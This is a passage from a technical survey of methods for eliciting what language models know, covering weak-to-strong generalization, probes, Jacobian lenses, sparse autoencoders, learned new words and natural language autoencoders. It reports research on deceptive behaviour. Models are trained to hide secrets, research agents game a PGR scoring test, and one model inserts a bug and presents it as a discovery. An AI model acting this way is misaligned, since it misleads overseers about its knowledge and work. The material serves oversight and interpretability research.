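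Wen and colleagues also had the model decide which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task at which it is better than people. Five human annotators averaged 60%. The unsupervised method reached about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels, which the bloggers had reported themselves. This is good evidence that human accuracy does not have to be the limit. But the method found only distinctions that were already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

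Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspect that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are, because truth is often the most prominent feature in them. They took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one solution at random. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that methods find whichever feature is most prominent. On statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly every method followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. Combining many probes helped with some distractions but was not reliable.

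### Strong students and weak teachers

An overseer will usually have some labels, even if many are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case by replacing the fallible human with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

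$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

Suppose the small teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the large student trained on the teacher's labels gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 85%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 0.6. It would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher and 1 if the student did as well as the model trained on correct answers.

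Student models almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 standard language datasets, a model from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half the performance gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, an important task in training assistants.

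These results bear on the worry about reporters that simulate human answers, because here too the training rewards imitation of a fallible supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than its teacher. The student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. The researchers further discouraged copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the teacher's. For the weakest teacher and strongest student on the language datasets, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

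A human supervisor is probably harder to surpass than a smaller model, for two reasons. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas its training did little to teach it the mistakes of a smaller model. Its training text also includes many examples of people doing these tasks well, so the right answers may be unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues point out that there would be no such examples for knowledge beyond the human level.

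An average such as PGR also doesn't show which errors remain. The student in the worked example still gets a quarter of the questions wrong, and these could include every case where someone deceived the teacher. An overseer trying to detect tampering would care far more about those cases than about the average.

Later studies have found that the effect depends heavily on conditions. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student are close in size, which is discouraging if the gap between people and models keeps growing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained image classifiers on one kind of picture and tested them on another. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

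The highest scores have come from AI systems doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. One of their methods, which adapted CCS, had a PGR of 0.93. It searched for a truth direction without labels, used the weak teacher's labels to decide which end meant "true", and gave less weight to examples where the direction and the labels disagreed. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems. When the researchers tried another method with their production training system, it did not significantly improve a preference dataset for Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

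The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score each time. They used the scores to search for better methods, and sometimes to exploit the test. On the mathematics problems, for example, they found that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without drawing on the strong model's knowledge. An overseer whose questions have no known answers could not supply these scores. The result therefore shows that a good method exists for this dataset, and that agents can find it when someone who has the correct labels scores their predictions.

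### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

A more cautious overseer might train a probe only on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it also works on the rest. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts 31 + 25 = 66, where the first digit of the sum is one too high. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, using 12 datasets and eight base models.

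A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to report either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. Both fit the training data perfectly, just as the direct translator and the human simulator did in the vault. Bob's questions distinguish the two because the model's output on them is false. Probes on the middle layers mostly still reported the correct answer. Probes on later layers sometimes reported the model's output instead, so an overseer who picked the wrong layer could get a probe that repeated Bob's mistakes.

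In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored an AUROC of 0.79. The floor was 0.53, the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe therefore recovered about 0.26 of the 0.34 gap, or 75% when calculated from unrounded scores. CCS recovered 54% when it used only Alice's easy questions. Because CCS needs no labels, it should be able to use all the questions, but it recovered just 15% when it did, which undermines the main reason for avoiding labels, at least on these models.

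Mallen and colleagues also tried a less ambitious tool that only flags anything unusual. It learned the normal pattern of probe outputs across all layers from Alice's easy questions, then distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worst on datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it wasn't just reacting to his name. An overseer could use the tool to identify suspicious answers, but not to find out what the right answers were.

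Quirky models are still a favourable case. Their training included correct answers under Alice's name, which may have made the truth easier to find, and Bob's errors follow simple rules. In a more demanding test of generalisation from easy to hard tasks, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, the methods' confidence scores were about as high for the opinions, which have no agreed answer, as for the mathematics, so an overseer could not rely on those scores to know when the model had an answer.

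### Models that keep secrets

In the experiments described so far, the model did nothing to hide its knowledge beyond giving a wrong answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed instructions written in a code but would not reveal them. A third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then asked a weaker language model, the auditor, to guess the secret from one conversation and the output of an elicitation tool.

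Some of the tools read activations. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last and lists the words the model would predict from it, while sparse autoencoders supply descriptions of the active directions. On ordinary conversations, both improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. They gave almost no help when the researchers applied them to the original model, before it had learned the secret, so the useful information came from the secret-keeping model's internals.

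When the auditor asked for the secret outright, a simpler method worked better than tools that read activations. The auditor wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender, although nearly every method failed on the secret word. The activation tools did worse partly because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it. An explainer that reads one reply can therefore miss information the model has and would use in another.

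How such models are trained can also mislead experimenters. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had reported much better results for activation-based tools on the secret-word model. They then realised that training on so few examples had left traces of the secret throughout the model's activations, which gave these tools an artificial advantage. Mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations removed that advantage. A few months earlier, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) had also found such tools effective on a model of this kind.

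To avoid relying on implanted secrets, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, Qwen3 models often give false answers but sometimes true ones, which suggests they have the information. The researchers collected 90 questions and over 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention, taking the facts from an uncensored model and checking them with another.

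Several simple methods got the censored model to state more of the facts. One was to drop the usual chat format and have the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Others were to show it examples of truthful answers, or to train it further on honesty in unrelated subjects. To detect false answers, the researchers asked the censored model to judge its own replies, and it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run. These results are encouraging for an overseer who has labels only for other subjects, but no method removed every falsehood. The "Unbiased AI" is also a character, as Alice was, and Casademunt and colleagues could tell that it was more truthful because they had a list of facts to compare it with.

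### What the answer key leaves out

All these experiments need a list of correct answers. Researchers use it to score the tests and, in weak-to-strong experiments, to set the ceiling. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it limits the conclusions to questions that somebody could already answer. An overseer who applied the same probe to an open question would get an answer but have no way to score it. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures in that situation could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm. Success on questions with hidden answers makes a method more credible for open questions only to the extent that the two kinds of question are alike, and the later experiments show how much small differences can matter.

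The experimenters also supply the question. They ask whether a sum is correct, whether a command is malicious or whether a man wrote a blog post, and they already have the concept each question uses. The experiments therefore test whether a tool can report a fact the overseer does not know. They do not test whether it could find a regularity that nobody had thought to ask about, or report a concept the overseer lacks. This is also true of the experiments with secrets, where the auditor did not know that the word was "gold" but knew what gold was.

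The probes that found "Banana" and "Shed" come closest to discovering something nobody asked for. They divided the reviews by a feature unrelated to the question, and the researchers recognised it because they had put it there. If the model had instead learned an unfamiliar feature for itself, the probe would have returned the same kind of output, a direction in the activations and a score for each review. Someone would still have had to work out what the high-scoring reviews had in common, and might have had no word for it.

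## Tools that read from a fixed vocabulary, and attempts to enlarge it

An interpretability tool can only give results from a set that someone has defined. For a linear probe, the researcher chooses the set of labels before training. A probe whose only labels are "past" and "present" will assign one of them even to a shopping list, which has no tense. Adding a third label, "neither", would prevent that mistake, but the probe would still only classify tense. The Bau Lab mentions this dependence on predefined labels as a reason for looking at activations without a probe.

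An obvious source of a longer list is the language model's own vocabulary, which contains many thousands of tokens.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which auditors used on the secret-keeping models, takes its answers from this vocabulary. An anonymous blog post, *interpreting GPT*, introduced it. The lens takes the step that the model normally applies after the last layer and applies it earlier. It multiplies the activation by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token, to give each token a score. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the reading is

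$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The logit lens works badly in early layers, because a model may store a concept along one direction there and along another at the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls it "often brittle" and adds a learned correction for each layer. The correction is trained to make the reading match the model's final prediction, which can hide the steps leading to that prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried the tuned lens on a question that the model could answer with "red" only by first working out that it was about Mars. The top reading was already "red" just over a third of the way through the network,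 so the lens hid the step about Mars.

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published an alternative in July 2026 called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It is based on cause and effect instead of prediction. A small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ changes the activations at the last layer, and a matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number there changes for each number altered earlier. The researchers computed this matrix at many positions in a thousand prompts and took the average:

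$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the position of the altered token, $t'$ is the same position or any later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and prompts. The reading is then

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to a single prompt, leaving a measure of which words the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

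Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation and a vocabulary of three words. The rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (−1, −1) for "table", and the activation at a middle layer is (0.5, 3). Leaving out the rescaling, the logit lens gives the words scores of 0.5, 3 and −3.5, so "eight" gets a probability of 92%. But suppose the later layers swap the two numbers, so that

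$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The J-lens then gives 92% to "spider".

If $J_\ell h_\ell$ is (2, 2), "spider" and "eight" get almost 50% each. A reader cannot tell whether the model represents both a spider and the number eight, or one other thing that lies between them and has no row of its own. The softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the words on the list, even when none of them fits.

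### What a model can and cannot report

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activation's component along the "spider" direction with one along the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps changed the answer to match the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5, so in those cases the lens had found something the model was using.

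These directions also affect what the model can report about itself. The researchers measured the average activation for prompts about a given concept and split it into a part they could build from at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance across concepts. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the first part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the much larger remainder instead, this happened in only 5%.

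The model also uses information that the J-lens does not show. Language models can continue a text with fixed line lengths and break lines in about the right place, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared at many positions in the same text. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to one such question from 46 to 65, but did not change where the model broke lines when it was only continuing the text.

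The J-lens missed the count even though its vocabulary includes numbers. The lens detects only what is ready to be put into words, and the model was using the count in a form that was not. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and that together they account for at most 10% of the variance. The lens gives unreadable results in roughly the first third of the network, and the researchers do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or the lens fails to read what is there.

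An overseer can still learn things from the J-lens that nobody thought to ask about. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, decided to insert one, and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. A probe for fakery could have detected this too, but only if someone had already trained one. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a harmful behaviour could become so automatic that it bypasses the directions the lens reads, as line-breaking does.

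### Concepts without a token

Many concepts have no token of their own. In the J-lens, blackmail appears as "black", photosynthesis as "phot", and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) as two separate words. Readers can usually reassemble these because they know the whole expression, but a concept that nobody has named is harder to recognise. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, some weighted mixture of tokens can generally reproduce any activation. But if the mixture needs hundreds of tokens with small weights, none will stand out at the top of the ranking, and the full mixture will be too long for anyone to use as a definition.

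To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get $\mu_w$, and computed a direction

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average for all the words, $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary, and $\lambda I$ is a small addition that keeps the calculation stable. This direction separates passages that lead up to $w$ from passages that lead up to other words. The template lens showed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But a person still has to choose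 the words beforehand, and the method sometimes skips ahead to the answer as the tuned lens does.

A more compute-intensive version, the "oracle lens", trains a second model to propose phrases instead of choosing from a list. It produced "personal leverage over him" at an innocuous word in an email that gave the model under study material for blackmail. Phrases can also express how concepts are related. The J-lens might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" together, but not which belongs to which.

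Gurnee and colleagues cannot make sense of some J-lens readings. They do not know whether these are noise from the averaging, signs of a concept with no single-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise. An overseer looking for an unfamiliar concept would therefore have to search among the readings that are easiest to dismiss as errors.

### Improvements and independent tests

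Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. The original gives every token position equal weight in the average, although some positions contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each group. In practice, this mostly discards groups that give poor readings. The new method also changes how the Jacobians are computed and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but its readings still come from the model's token vocabulary.

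In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed mathematically what the J-lens measures. They describe its reading as an average over the words the model is expected to produce, and find that this average depends mostly on a few concepts and the near future. This helps explain why the lens works well for a step the model is about to use, and gives less reason to expect the lens to show knowledge that the model is not close to putting into words.

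Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B (reported in the collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses during an audit, but he expects many false positives and does not think it will reliably flag everything important.

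The method takes little enough computation for outsiders to try on small models. *The Jacobian lens* describes computing the averages for Qwen3.5-0.8B from 100 prompts in about 11 hours on a laptop. But the J-lens may not work well on every model. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found it worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the much older GPT-2, even after averaging over 150 text sequences instead of 30. One measure in that test was how highly each lens ranked the correct answer. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worse at predicting a model's output, which they do not count as a defect because they designed it to show what comes before the output. But the J-lens also did worse on a GPT-2 task where it should have done better. The small number of prompts is probably not the whole explanation, because in Sonnet 4.5 as few as ten were enough for the J-lens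 to beat the logit lens at finding intermediate steps.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds its directions

A sparse autoencoder does not start from words at all. As Cunningham and colleagues described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), it is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A researcher first runs the target model on a great deal of text and saves the activations from one layer. The autoencoder then computes

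$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The list $f$ has one number for every direction in the dictionary and is usually many times longer than $h$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length one, and $\hat{h}$ is the attempt to rebuild the original activation. Training adjusts all the $W$s and $b$s to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

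where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using too many directions, or using them too strongly. Some newer versions simply limit how many can be active at once.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reconstruct the activation perfectly by using the first direction with a strength of 3 and the second with a strength of 4, or by using only the third with a strength of 5. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours using the third direction alone. If that direction turns out to be active whenever a text is about islands, the autoencoder has learned a feature for islands even though nobody specified that concept.

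This procedure does not rely on human vocabulary, so it can find a direction for a concept that has no name. However, the dictionary may omit a rare concept because including it would reduce the loss too little, and it may never include a concept that the model does not store as a direction. The dictionary also depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained large autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. So a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

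### How features get their names

The autoencoder returns features identified only by number, so someone still has to work out what each one represents, usually by collecting the texts in which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. No person could do this for millions of features, so researchers now use language models for it.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set out the basic method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to individual neurons, but it works the same way for autoencoder features. GPT-4 first received excerpts marked with the neuron's activity at each token and wrote a short label. It then received new, unmarked excerpts and predicted the activity from the label alone. The score was essentially the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Most labels scored poorly, and only a little over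 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

Bills and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron might represent a single concept for which people have no word. Even the best label for such a neuron would score low. But a low score can also mean that the labelling model missed an ordinary pattern or that the feature responds to several unrelated things. A person cannot tell these cases apart from the score alone, and will miss the unnamed concept entirely if they look only at well-labelled features.

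A high score can hide an unfamiliar concept as well. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 1,000 texts. Its label, "favourable reviews", also fits 100 texts, and the feature is active in 90 of them. The correlation is 0.89, which most people would accept. But the feature is active in ten texts that are not favourable reviews and inactive in ten that are. Those twenty texts may be noise, or they may show where the model's concept differs from the human one.

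Later methods reduced the computation needed to label features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), replaced predicting a feature's activity at every token with simpler tests, such as asking a model to use the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. They also tested labels against what happens when someone changes the feature's strength, which explained some features that looked meaningless from the input alone. The logit lens can also label a feature by the tokens it makes more likely, but this again limits labels to the model's fixed vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of autoencoder features lie close to the J-lens directions, and that the rest mostly seemed to track grammar and other low-level details. That description of the rest depends on the features having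 been interpreted correctly, and an unfamiliar concept could easily have received a familiar label.

A modern dictionary may contain directions that human vocabulary doesn't cover, but its labels are still written in that vocabulary. A researcher could leave a feature unlabelled and use its number instead, for example to find more texts that activate it or to steer the model. This avoids a misleading name, but people can't use the number to refer to the feature when they prompt the model.

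### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words that both people and models can use. They argue that researchers looking for human concepts in a machine tend to find them, because an approximate match looks like a success. A new word is a reminder that the concept is still unfamiliar. A good word, such as "doomscroll", is general enough to be useful in many situations but specific enough to be informative. A complete description of a network's arithmetic is too detailed, and a statement such as "this chess program doesn't mind losing pieces for a better position" is too vague.

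Hewitt and colleagues argue that a system that does what nobody knows how to do will have concepts nobody has. This is their reply to the objection that the problem will disappear as models learn from more data and become more like us, which they say may have looked true while machines were catching up with people. They also point to meaningless changes to a prompt that drastically alter a model's response, which people still cannot explain.

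Others argue that existing words are enough if descriptions can be long. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible, but compare it to having to describe what a house is every time we mention one. Without the word "house", we would also lack "houseboat" and "courthouse". They are therefore arguing only that current vocabulary is too cumbersome, although their title suggests that it could never express what a machine represents.

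They also argue that a complete map of a model's internal parts would not remove the need for words, since biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still do not understand how it works. They recognise that a word only lets people refer to a concept. To understand the concept, people must already know enough to learn it with help, as a chess champion may be able to learn a strategy that a beginner could not follow.

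### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues add one new token $w$ with its own embedding $E_w$, the list of numbers that stands for the token before the first layer. They start from the embedding of an existing word such as "ensure". They then write prompts that contain the new word and pair each with two responses: a chosen response $y_c$, which shows the intended meaning, and a rejected response $y_r$, which does not. Training solves

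$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ is the prompt, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the chosen response becomes more likely, both in itself and compared with the rejected one. Only $E_w$ changes. If nobody uses the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

Their first experiment taught a small Gemma model a word for keeping to a requested length. They trained it on 700 instructions that asked for either 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, with responses in the requested range marked as preferred over responses outside it. On new instructions, the original model never kept to either range when they asked in ordinary English, but many more responses did when they replaced "ensure" with the new word. For example, its tiramisu recipe was 344 words too short when they asked in ordinary English and within the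 range when they used the new word.

They also trained a word for variety and tested it by having the model guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the right number within 10 guesses, since $1 - (8/9)^{10} \approx 0.69$, and more than 99% within 40. The original model nearly always chose 5 or 7, so its expected chance after 100 guesses was about 20%. The new word made the guesses much more varied and greatly increased the chance of success.

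In both experiments, people already had the concept and taught it to the model. To get a concept from the model instead, the researchers had Gemma write seven answers to each of 50 instructions and grade them from 1 to 5. They then trained a word on the contrast between its highest-graded and lowest-graded answers, so that it would mean "good" by the model's own standard. When asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote answers that it graded 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for one that was extremely *not* good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused, and refusals were often the answers it graded lowest. The difference in grades is modest, but the experiment let people use one of the model's standards without first describing it.

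### Asking what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could explain new words it had learned. They taught Gemma-3-4B-IT words for seven simple kinds of answer, using only examples of answers and no definitions, and then asked it to describe each word or list synonyms. When asked about the word for intentionally incorrect answers, the model described such answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

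An explanation like this could be invented, so the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the explanation and checked whether the model behaved in the same way. If $s$ is the resulting score on some measure, they calculated

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{examples}} - s_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

where $s_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the score for the model's usual answers and $s_{\text{examples}}$ is the score for the answers it was trained on. A result of 100% means that the explanation changed the model's behaviour as much as the training examples called for. The long descriptions in this test were summaries that a stronger model wrote from Gemma's answers to a set of questions.

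| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions often worked almost as well as the new words, though the one for using "like" did not. But this test only shows that a description causes the right behaviour, and a person might still be misled by it. The description for incorrect answers was an instruction to give a single random word, refuse, or make spelling mistakes. It produced answers graded as even more incorrect than the examples, but a person reading the description would expect broken answers, not ones that are simply false.

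Gemma also suggested stranger synonyms, such as "lack" for the word that meant "one sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" produced about 65% of the intended change. It also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. If an overseer relied on one model to check another's explanation, the two could agree on a word that would mislead any human reader.

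### Using a concept before understanding it

The same researchers also taught Gemma a concept that would be difficult for a person to apply. An answer counted as "likely" if a stronger Gemini model gave it a higher probability than it gave a reference answer. A person who knows this definition still cannot reliably tell from reading two answers which one Gemini would give the higher probability. Gemma, which also had no access to Gemini's probabilities, produced likely answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead.

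The researchers trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers containing more numbers, then combined them. When asked for answers with all three properties, the model scored 0.48 on a combined measure of success with the new words, compared with 0.39 with examples. But the concepts were not cleanly separate. When the model was asked only for likely answers, 63% were also short, and when it was asked for likely answers with more numbers, only 24% were likely.

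A person can therefore request a property, combine it with others and measure the results before understanding what the property consists of. Similarly, a colour-blind decorator who orders paint by its code can get the same shade every time and mix it with another, but cannot see whether it suits the room.

A new word is more useful for controlling a model than for learning from it. Someone must first collect examples of the concept or have a way of scoring answers, so the method cannot draw attention to a concept that nobody has noticed. If the model's concept is mistaken, the word will reproduce the mistake. If Gemma had graded flattering answers highest, its word for "good" would have produced flattery, and people could have discovered this only by reading the answers and judging them by a human standard.

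## Explainers that describe activations in free text

A tool that returns tokens or numbered features can report only the items on its list. Several research groups have instead trained language models to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary sentences. Such an explainer can combine words into descriptions that nobody prepared in advance, but it also has more ways to fabricate.

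The best-known method is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related design at about the same time.

### A round trip through English

Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA encodes an activation and then reconstructs it, but the encoding is a short English text. One language model, the verbalizer, writes the text from the activation, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the text. Both start as copies of the target model, which does not change.

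The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector in four or five short passages. The activation replaces one word's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer does not receive the target model's input text, and the reconstructor receives only the verbalizer's description. The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. A learned formula converts the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original.

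If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 .$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means that the NLA does no better than guessing the average every time.

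Training the reconstructor is straightforward because the recorded activation is the right answer. The verbalizer has no correct description to train on, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward outputs more likely. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is minus its reconstruction error. Suppose four descriptions have errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The average error is 0.4, so training makes the last description more likely and the first one less likely.

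An untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and described what a language model would be thinking about there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

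### What a good score can leave out

Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean, and an NLA reconstructs them with an average squared error of 30, so its FVE is 0.70. Suppose also that whenever the target model represents the user as lying, the activation shifts by 1 unit in a direction that represents nothing else, and that this happens in one activation out of a hundred. If the NLA never mentioned lying, its squared error on those activations would rise from about 30 to 31. The average error would rise by only 0.01, and the FVE would fall from 0.7000 to 0.6999. Even on those activations, the verbalizer might reduce the error by more than 1 if it described the topic in the space it would have used to mention lying.

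In the Jacobian lens experiments, a component that accounted for only 6 to 7% of an activation's variance largely determined which concept the model named when asked what it was thinking of.

There is some evidence that training crowds out useful information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and tested them at intervals. All their scores improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model was solving a mathematics problem or when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information an auditor wants with information more useful for reconstruction.

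### Where the explainer's assumptions come in

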